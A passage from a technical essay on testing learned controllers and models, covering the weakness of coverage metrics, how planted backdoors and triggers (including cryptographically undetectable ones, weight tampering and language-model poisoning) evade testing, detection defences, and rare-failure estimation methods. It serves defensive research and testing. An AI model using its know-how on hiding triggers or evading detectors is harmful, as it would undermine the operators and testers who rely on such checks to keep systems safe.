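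None of this would have helped testers find the backdoor, because they needed the trigger before they could add it to the test set. Once they had it, they didn't need coverage, because the network's accuracy fell from 98.5% on the clean set to 89.6% on the set with 100 triggered images, a clearer warning than any of the 14 coverage measures gave.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage tended to find more ordinary, accidental faults. Most of the research on this predates 2025 and concerns small image classifiers.

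The most careful of the older studies is by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They first grouped similar misread images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, because a network that misreads 50 similar images may have one weakness instead of 50. To check this grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one cluster at a time. The retrained networks then read about two thirds of that cluster's remaining images correctly, but less than a third of the images in other clusters.

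They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether the sets with higher coverage contained more faults. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Across four of their networks, neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with faults in two of 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. On one network, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of −0.28 with faults for sets of 100 images and +0.27 for sets of 200. Both were statistically significant, so higher coverage went with fewer faults at one size and more faults at the other.

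Geometric diversity, which ignores the tested network's neurons, did better. It uses a separate, ready-made network to convert each image into a list of features, then calculates the volume these lists span. Its correlation with faults was consistent but weak, between 0.25 and 0.39 in all 20 comparisons, so a tester who relied on it would often choose the wrong test set.

Yang and colleagues replicated earlier work by Yan and colleagues to test whether coverage helps developers improve a network. They retrained image classifiers on growing collections of altered images that the network misread and that raised coverage. The networks' quality did not rise steadily with coverage. They also found no significant difference, on any of 11 measures of quality, between these networks and others retrained on misread images that did not raise coverage. Methods that generated failures by following the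 network's gradients caused significantly more errors than methods guided by coverage.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises three other early studies with similar results. Harel-Canada and colleagues found no strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and finding defects. Li and colleagues found that the existing measures could not distinguish between test sets of the same size that had different error rates on natural images. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness. A more recent survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), lists further studies in which coverage correlated weakly with robustness and had no strong positive correlation with fairness.

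### The replies from coverage's defenders

Some researchers accepted these results and concluded that the early measures counted the wrong things. They have proposed at least three kinds of replacement.

Under surprise adequacy, which dates from 2019, a test is more surprising the further its neuron outputs are from those that the training data produced. This distance has no upper limit, so surprise coverage sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into buckets and counts how many buckets the tests reach. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied two versions, and the correlation between one of them and the number of faults ranged from −0.25 to 0.30, with no consistent pattern. A tester who measured surprise on the three neurons would also struggle to catch the narrow window, because the neurons' outputs inside the window are almost the same as at s = 0.5.

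Xie and colleagues argue that coverage should be based on how a network reaches its decisions. Their method works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each neuron contributed. The most important neurons in each layer form a "critical decision path". They extract these paths from the training data, merge similar ones, and give credit to tests whose paths or neuron outputs differ from them. The paths do seem to matter, because blocking their neurons changed the network's answer in 98.9% of cases on average. Xie and colleagues also report that path coverage could distinguish test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors, which Li and colleagues had found the older measures could not do. Of the replies, this one has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from the method's inventors and was gathered on image classifiers. Like the other measures,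 path coverage can only score tests that someone has already thought of.

The third proposal is Neural Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. For each layer, it measures how much the neurons' outputs vary and how much they vary together. The score for a layer of m neurons is the sum of the absolute values of all the covariances between neurons, divided by m². The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good measure and argued that only NLC met them all.

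Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC is not a coverage measure, because its score can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose that two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron. The score, which here is the variance of the outputs, is 100. If the tester adds two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the score drops to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the score stays at 100.

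The effect shows up in practice. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, and the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total, so the score said little about the rest of the network. NLC has no maximum either, so it cannot tell a tester when to stop. (Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to invent surprise adequacy and so have an interest in a rival method, but anyone can check the arithmetic.)

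Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend coverage against some of its critics, arguing that it is different from the power to reveal faults. A test set of only adversarial examples may find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, so it shouldn't necessarily score higher than a broad set that finds none. They would prefer to judge coverage measures against real developers' mistakes or deliberately inserted faults, though they note that no comprehensive collection of real faults exists. This is a fair objection to the many studies that used only adversarial examples, but it applies less to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who used natural images and counted each weakness once.

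### What the 2026 evidence adds

Ren and colleagues carried out the broadest recent test, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are small or old by current standards, but much larger than the digit-recognition networks in the early studies. The team also separated the effect of adding inputs that fool the model from the effect of adding any new inputs, which earlier researchers had often confused. Adding any new input to a test set tends to raise coverage, so a rise after adding inputs that fool the model does not prove that the measure responds to errors.

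For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made two altered copies of the set. In one, small changes such as a misspelt word made the model give the wrong answer. In the other, similar changes left the answer right. If coverage responds to errors, the first copy should raise it by clearly more than the second. Some of the results, averaged over each type of model, were:

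| Type of model | Measure | Rise from harmless changes | Rise from changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (such as BERT) | Neuron boundary | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Encoder (such as BERT) | Strong neuron activation | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Encoder-decoder (such as T5) | Neuron boundary | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Decoder (such as Llama-2) | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The last row shows one of the few large differences, and in the third row the harmless changes raised coverage more than those that caused errors. Across all combinations of model and measure, the texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the measures respond to errors, but too weakly to be of much use. NLC usually fell when Ren and colleagues added either kind of text, as expected from the argument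 about variance.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It rose as expected in 26 of 33 combinations when the texts were more widely spread, and in 30 of 33 when they were more evenly balanced between categories. A developer could use coverage to notice that a test set is too uniform, although Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no such link between coverage and diversity in images. Ren and colleagues call the current measures "largely a placebo" for exposing errors.

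In their experiment, the model failed on half of the inputs in the enlarged test set, and coverage still barely distinguished that set from one with no failures. A tester looking for a trigger like the one in Case B would have no failing inputs in the test set and would be relying on the coverage score to detect that one was missing.

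## How well can a planted trigger hide from testing?

Coverage scores do not show whether the tests missed a trigger, so a tester has to hit it by luck or find it with a cleverer search. In Case B, the number of bits determines the odds of hitting it by luck.

### The arithmetic of Case B

Suppose that in undisturbed flight each of the 64 chosen bits is as random as a coin toss. The probability that all 64 match the pattern on a given decision is

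2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

The controller makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the probability of the pattern coming up by chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per flight hour, or 1/500,000 of aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. One aircraft would fly for about 58 billion years between matches, and each match would turn the aircraft the wrong way for only a tenth of a second.

The controller therefore easily meets the one-in-a-billion target in natural use. But an attacker who can influence the sensors can keep sending the pattern until the two aircraft collide.

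Testers can try inputs much faster than an aircraft meets them, but at a billion random inputs a second, they would still need 585 years on average to hit the 64-bit pattern. A thousand of the graphics processors described earlier, each running a small collision-avoidance network about 500 million times a second, would need a little over a year. An attacker can cancel this advantage by lengthening the pattern to 80 bits, which takes almost no extra effort and multiplies the search time by 65,536, to about 80,000 years.

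When someone can choose the controller's input, its failure rate is roughly the rate of successful attacks. One successful attack in 100 million flight hours would be ten times aviation's limit. Engineers cannot predict from tests of the controller how often people will attack it, so a failure rate is the wrong measure. They need to know instead whether a trigger exists, who could have planted it and who can reach the sensors.

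### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, no practical search can find a trigger sooner than random guessing, provided that certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier with two possible answers, such as a bank's program for approving or refusing loans. A dishonest company can replace the agreed training procedure with one that produces a similar model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

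The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest company's models from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. Roughly, a test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the models and inputs grow. Trying every input is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of inputs to try.

A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. A white-box tester also has the training data and a full description of the network, including every weight.

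### Testers who see only inputs and outputs

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model can contain a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature. A tester without the secret key cannot find such an input, so the model gives the same output as a clean model in every test. The result applies to any classifier, including a controller trained by any method to choose between left and right. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of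 modern cryptography depends on them.

This hides the trigger much better than in Case B, where one input recovered after a crash would reveal the pattern. With a signature, recorded attacks do not help anyone make new ones. Even a tester who reads all the weights cannot work out an input that sets off the backdoor. But that tester might notice that the network contains machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

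The input to the controller in Case B is also too small for this attack. It has 128 bits, and signatures in common use are several hundred bits long. A camera image could easily hold a signature.

### Testers who see the weights

The white-box result is narrower because it covers only networks with one inner layer whose weights are randomly generated and then fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can detect this, even with access to all the weights and training data.

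| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one inner layer of random, untrained neurons |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard, or finding a faint pattern in random data is |
| Can someone who has seen an attack make new ones? | No | Yes, after a single example |

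Modern controllers usually have several layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. So the result does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a typical deep controller from someone who examines its weights.

It also does not show that the backdoors researchers find in practice are undetectable. Attackers usually plant these by tampering with training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that this leaves statistical traces. If a detector misses one, the detector may simply be poor.

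A customer cannot rely on a little further training to erase a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but stays exactly the same under further training by the usual method.

### Attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement

Simpler attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers have often been very successful. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose triggers by optimisation instead of by hand. Their targets included controllers whose input is a short list of numbers, as in Case B. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen action up to 99.94% of the time.

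Sequential triggers are even harder to hit by chance. Yu and colleagues tested one in which a small patch appears in a different corner of the screen in each of four consecutive frames. If a random test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each step, it would match all four only once in a trillion attempts. In two-player games, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the victim's sensors. In one simulated contest, a backdoored player won 48.7% of its games normally and 18.3% when the opponent made the trigger moves. In the air, the equivalent would be another aircraft flying a particular series of manoeuvres.

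An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training process. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one attack that alters the weights of a finished model within minutes, without any training data. Another hides in a software component that developers use during training, so retraining the controller with the same component restores the backdoor. A laboratory's test results don't apply to a copy whose weights were altered after the tests. The laboratory can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it tested so that operators can check that they are installing the same file.

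*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports the most realistic experiment, which used a TurtleBot3 robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The attackers could change only what the camera saw, by placing a printed patch on the floor. The patch made the robot turn, stop or drive at an obstacle. A single fixed design worked in only 43.4% of runs, because the laser readings differed each time and the camera saw the patch from different angles and in different light. Training with a varied family of patches raised the success rate to 83.5%.

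| Attack | Attacker's action taken when the trigger was present | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues, altered weights, six Atari games | 99–100% | 85–100% of a clean model's |
| Vyas and colleagues, software component, same games | 23–100% | 76–100% of a clean model's |
| *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, robot trained with the PPO algorithm | 83.5% | Reached the goal in 89.1% of runs (clean robot: 91.1%) |
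| *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, robot trained with the TRPO algorithm | 76.3% | Reached the goal in 90.7% of runs (clean robot: 93.4%) |

The robot's normal performance drops too little to be a useful warning. A tester would need about 3,500 runs with each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 91.1% to 89.1%. The tester would also need a clean robot for comparison, which the customer of an outside supplier rarely has.

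The robot experiment also shows that Case B is an idealised attack. A trigger that requires 64 exact bits would fail if sensor noise changed one of them. A real attacker needs a trigger that tolerates noise, which means that more inputs will activate it. Such a trigger can still be hard to find. A floor patch, for example, can work at many sizes and brightness levels and still never appear in a test unless somebody prints it.

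### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers by planning, much as a chess program searches for good moves. It plays the opponent against the suspect controller in a simulator, trying many sequences of moves and exploring further along those that lower the controller's reward. It does not need access to the controller's weights. The table shows the share of searches, each of up to 1,000 simulated episodes, that found at least one working trigger.

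| Simulated task | Random search | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Race between humanoid robots | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that responds readily | 1.3% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 73.5% |

The program reported no triggers in clean controllers. These are good results, but random search also found the trigger in more than half of attempts with four-legged robots, so that trigger cannot have been very narrow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers.

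Case B would defeat this search because the search depends on partial success, such as a move that makes the controller stumble slightly and so helps show where to look next. In Case B, an input that matches 63 of the 64 bits produces normal steering, just as an input that matches none does, so planning has no advantage over guessing.

The search also needs a measure that gets worse when the backdoor is active, and reward may not. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor for controllers that must earn reward while staying within a safety limit. The trigger makes the controller break the limit and is designed to keep its reward at least as high as before. Chen and colleagues note that testers can use other measures, such as safety violations. For collision avoidance, the distance between the two aircraft is an obvious choice.

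### Reconstructing triggers and inspecting weights

With access to the weights, a tester can try to work backwards from the harmful output to the input that causes it. SHINE and BIRD, two defences for reinforcement learning, do this to reconstruct a likely trigger, then retrain the controller to ignore it. Vyas and colleagues tried both on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. With the trigger present, the repaired controllers scored about 20 after an older attack that poisons the training data, but about −20 after the attack that alters finished weights. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance even after corresponding with its first author, although two other teams got good results with it against simple triggers.

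Complex triggers are harder to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted backdoors in language models that responded only when all of their secret strings appeared in the text. An existing reconstruction method proposed likely triggers, and a second model learned the rule from the backdoored model's responses to them. With one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than when learning from perfectly labelled data. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

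Other testers look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity, which Vyas and colleagues consider more promising for controllers than examining inputs. This method can work against ordinary backdoors, but if the white-box theorem's assumptions hold, it cannot work on the special networks the theorem covers.

### Watching the controller's behaviour

Yu and colleagues propose to catch the backdoor in use without looking for its trigger. Their system, BehaviorGuard, first records how often a clean controller chooses each action. In operation, it calculates a drift score at every step:

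D = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the controller currently gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If the score stays above the 95th percentile of clean-step scores for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing about half of the controller's actions with reference actions from clean runs.

In the Atari game Breakout, a backdoored controller scored 445 normally, 33 with the trigger present, and 518 with the trigger present and BehaviorGuard running. The area under the detection curve was above 0.90 in all four Atari games, so a randomly chosen backdoored run had more than a 90% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Setting up BehaviorGuard and running 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

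These numbers would not transfer easily to an aircraft. The system needs clean runs to learn from, and a customer with one suspect controller may have none. The reference action depends only on the time step. That may suit a game that starts the same way each time, but encounters between aircraft do not follow a fixed timetable. False alarms would also be common. If 5% of clean steps exceed the threshold independently, then at ten decisions a second, five in a row would occur about once every 90 flight hours, and more often if successive scores are similar.

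Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts the controller's choices even when no trigger is present. The black-box theorem contradicts this as a general claim, because a signature-based backdoor leaves the output unchanged on every input a tester can find. The shift may reliably indicate the attacks they tried, but they have not yet tested attackers who deliberately minimise it.

### Defence without detection

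An operator may be able to make a backdoor harmless even if a tester cannot find it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. If the pattern in Case B used the last eight bits of each of the eight sensor values, randomising those bits would leave even a deliberate attack with only a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of triggering the backdoor on each decision. This would reduce the precision of the readings, by about 219 feet for a distance reading that spans 56,000 feet. But an attacker who expected this defence could use the first eight bits of each value, which small amounts of noise rarely alter.

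Another proposal is for the customer to supply the random numbers for training and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This would protect a customer who only rents computing power, but not one who relies on the company to design the training.

In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their method requires knowing something about the function the model should compute. In the simplest case that function, f, is linear, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To avoid giving the model x, which might contain a trigger, the user picks a random r, gives the model x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The attacker cannot predict either input, so they almost never contain a trigger. The guarantees cover only functions with enough structure of this kind. Collision-avoidance advice, which switches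 abruptly between left and right, may not have it.

Paul Christiano and colleagues, also in 2024, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their setup, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that defence is feasible if the clean function belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's outputs for ordinary inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and raises an alarm whenever the two models' outputs differ.

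For a collision-avoidance controller, the copy would have to be very accurate, because an error rate of up to 3%, like that of the HCAS networks, would cause many false alarms.

Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, a class broad enough to include neural networks. The proof assumes that people can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Some functions therefore allow a defence and others do not, and nobody has shown which kind a typical flight controller is.

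### What an attacker can plant through data alone

In both negative theorems, the attacker can shape the model directly or control its random numbers. Kaneko considers a weaker attacker, who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor's rule, then the training procedure can learn that rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. This attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

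Kaneko tested how well a planted trigger can hide in four language models that read lists of 16 numbers. A secret rule determined which lists should produce a fixed phrase. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing, even after training on 10,000 triggered examples.

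This helps investigators more than testers. The defender needs a representative set of labelled triggered inputs, and a laboratory examining a new controller has none. After an attack, investigators might recover some from recorded sensor data. The fixed pattern in Case B would be easy to learn from a few examples, but the laboratory has no practical way to get any.

### Could honest training produce such a trigger?

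Testing cannot settle whether 64-bit triggers arise by accident, because finding an accidental one would take as long as finding a planted one. The indirect evidence suggests that accidental triggers this narrow are very unlikely.

A network can respond to 64 exact bits and nothing else only if many of its weights take suitable values together. Training adjusts weights to fit its examples, and honest examples don't push the weights toward that arrangement. In Kaneko's experiment, training failed to find a complicated rule even when thousands of examples followed it. The three-neuron network described earlier, with its window two millionths wide, needed a weight of a million, which ordinary training is unlikely to reach.

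Memorisation is a more plausible route. The models that failed to learn the complicated rule still gave the right response to 82% to 87% of their training examples. A network can therefore learn an odd response to particular inputs without learning a general rule. If an accidentally corrupted record paired one encounter with the wrong turn, the controller might memorise it. Testers can look for this by running the controller on its own training data and checking every answer against an independent source.

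Honest training also leaves hidden weaknesses, as adversarial examples show, but a planted trigger can work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input with d values, Goldwasser and colleagues report that naturally occurring adversarial examples typically need a change of about √d, while their white-box backdoor needs only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With 10,000 values and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, those changes are 100 and about 2.5. Anyone can also search for natural weaknesses without a secret key.

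Chen and colleagues found no triggers in clean controllers, but this is weak evidence that none exist, since the same search could miss a narrow one. Accidental failures are more likely to resemble Case A, where a whole kind of encounter goes wrong and similar encounters nearly do. Those near misses can guide a search program toward the failures.

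## Can directed search find failures that random tests miss?

Testers can steer their tests towards a failure instead of waiting for random tests to hit one. If they only want an example for the developers to fix, a single simulated crash is enough. Engineers call this kind of search falsification. Estimating how often the controller will fail in service is harder, because testers have to account for every way it can fail and how likely each one is.

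### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a rare failure rate. Testers draw n scenarios from a test distribution Q, in which failures are common, instead of the operational profile Op. Their estimate of the failure probability λ is

λ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

As before, I(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio Op(x)/Q(x) is the scenario's weight. A failure in a scenario that comes up a million times more often in testing than in service therefore counts as one millionth of a failure.

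Suppose each test of the controller in Case A is one simulated flight hour, so λ is 10⁻⁷. If the testers draw n flights from ordinary traffic, the relative error of their estimate (its standard error divided by the true value) is about 1/√(nλ). To reduce it to 10%, they need 100/λ flights, or a billion.

If testers know which encounter causes the failure and put it into one flight in ten, each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. When a share r of tests fail and all failures have equal weight, the relative error is √((1 − r)/(nr)). With r = 0.1 this is 3/√n, so 900 flights are enough for a relative error of 10%. About 90 fail, and the estimated failure probability per flight is 90 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 900 = 10⁻⁷.

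*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) derives the best possible test distribution, which contains only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in service. Every weight then equals λ, so one test would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing λ and all the failures, so practical methods search for failures and try to approximate it.

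### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an airliner collision-avoidance system then in development. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled software that the researchers could run but not read, so the same method would work on a neural network.

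A learning algorithm controls the chance events in a simulated encounter, in this case how the pilots fly when they are not following the system's advice. It earns a score with three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences score higher.
- If the encounter ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
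- If the encounter ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

The algorithm replays the encounter up to 2,000 times. It returns most often to choices that led to high scores and sometimes tries new ones. The miss distance makes the search much faster because it shows which of two safe encounters came closer to failing.

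A failure here was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system instructed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, which left them at similar heights. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

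Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the algorithm for making only one of them fail. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only TCAS failed. Developers could use the same comparison after retraining a controller to look for failures the previous version did not have.

The method does not estimate a failure rate, and it cannot prove that failures are absent. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no failure, there may have been none, or the search may have missed one.

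### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates a rate by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a collision-avoidance controller, the steps could be:

1. Simulate 20,000 encounters from ordinary traffic and record each miss distance.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest miss distances. The largest distance among these becomes the first threshold.
3. Create 20,000 new encounters by making small random changes to the ones kept, and reject any change that takes the miss distance back above the threshold. The rule for accepting changes also preserves the proportions found in real traffic.
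4. Repeat with a smaller threshold each time, until many of the encounters are collisions.

If F₁, F₂ and so on are the events of passing below each threshold, and the last of them, F_L, is a collision, the failure probability is

λ = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_(L−1))

Each factor is about one tenth, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes seven levels. With 20,000 simulations per level, as in an example from *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the total is 140,000 simulations instead of a billion.

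### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied controllers that fail too rarely to provide examples of failure. They learned instead from earlier versions of the same controller, which had failed more often.

While training the controller, the researchers recorded each starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the controller failed. They then trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To find a failure in the finished controller, they generated many random starting conditions, ran the controller only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this process until the controller failed.

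To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random starting condition for testing with probability √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure, and used importance sampling to correct for the uneven selection. They were therefore ten times as likely to test a start with 100 times the predicted probability of failure. Using the square root minimizes the estimate's error when the same start can lead to different outcomes.

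Researchers tried directed search on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over.

| Simulated episodes needed | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, racing car (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, racing car | 11,000 | 750 |
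| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows were within that factor 95% of the time. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the predictor to find a failure for the car, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes, and a developer could run that many random tests without seeing a failure.

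The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its earlier versions. Replaying old failures is not enough. One humanoid controller passed every starting condition it had failed on in training but failed on others. An attacker who planted a backdoor by altering the finished weights would also leave no trace of it in the training records.

### A commercial self-driving truck

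Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck, working with its developer, Torc Robotics. The software's path planner uses rules and numerical optimisation, so it is not strictly a learned controller, but the search treated it as a black box.

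In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search controlled the error in the truck's estimate of the car's position at each moment, and a failure was a collision with the car. Besides adaptive stress testing, the team used diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model, the kind used to produce images, to produce sequences of position errors. After each round, it keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains on them and generates more.

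| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% |

Random sampling can find failures in some driving software. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of randomly sampled runs, but the commercial software was much better.

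The percentages for the two directed methods measure how well each search had learned to cause collisions. They are not failure rates in service, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight them. Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions than DiFS, but its collisions involved much less likely position errors and were less varied, tending to follow a similar pattern. Of the nine collisions DiFS found, four were impossible to avoid by braking and five were failures of the planning software.

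To make hundreds of collisions useful to engineers, the team analyzed 300 error sequences from adaptive stress testing with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into three groups and reconstructed a typical error sequence for each. These typical sequences caused collisions in every scenario the team tried. However, all three groups came from a search that tends to repeat itself, so it may have missed other kinds of failure.

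### Rare outputs of language models

Language models increasingly work as agents that run code, manage files and make purchases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion chance of an agent deleting important data could produce many such losses. These models choose each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to a disaster on one run and not on others. The paper estimates how often a fixed request leads to a disaster, rather than searching for a request that triggers one.

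One directed search method samples text from a second copy of the model, whose parameters are adjusted to make the rare output more likely. It weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is a product of the ratios for each word, so small differences compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 words gives a weight of about 117. Training therefore also penalises the copy for moving too far from the original.

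Most of their tests measured the probability that a particular word would appear in the output, down to 10⁻⁹. They could check the estimates because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, whether or not it outputs that word. For 50-word outputs from GPT-2 Small, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while random sampling needed about 92 million. The method was still more than 800 times as efficient when training the copy was included.

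These are good results on an easy version of the problem. The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, are small and old, and they only wrote text rather than acting as agents. Training could also use the target word's probability as a guide long before the word appeared. When the target was three particular words appearing in any order, the best gain fell to about 11-fold, counting the training, and random sampling was more efficient for more common combinations.

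### When the search misses a region

The main weakness of importance sampling is that it can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁷, but nine tenths of it comes from a kind of encounter that the search never samples. The testers make the remaining kind fail in one test out of ten, so each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁷. After 900 tests they have about 90 failures and an estimate of 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of 10%. The estimate is ten times too low, but the testers cannot tell this from their data. With 90,000 tests the relative error would shrink to 1%, but the estimate would still be about 10⁻⁸.

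A test distribution that gives the missed failures only a tiny chance helps very little. If one test in a million hits one of them, the estimate is correct on average, but about 999 times out of 1,000, a set of 900 tests will include none and the testers will still report 10⁻⁸. Otherwise, one failure with a weight of 0.09 raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high.

A search can easily settle on one region when there are several. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, give a toy system with two inputs, each following a standard bell curve, that fails when

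5 − x₂ − 0.7(x₁ − 0.1)² ≤ 0

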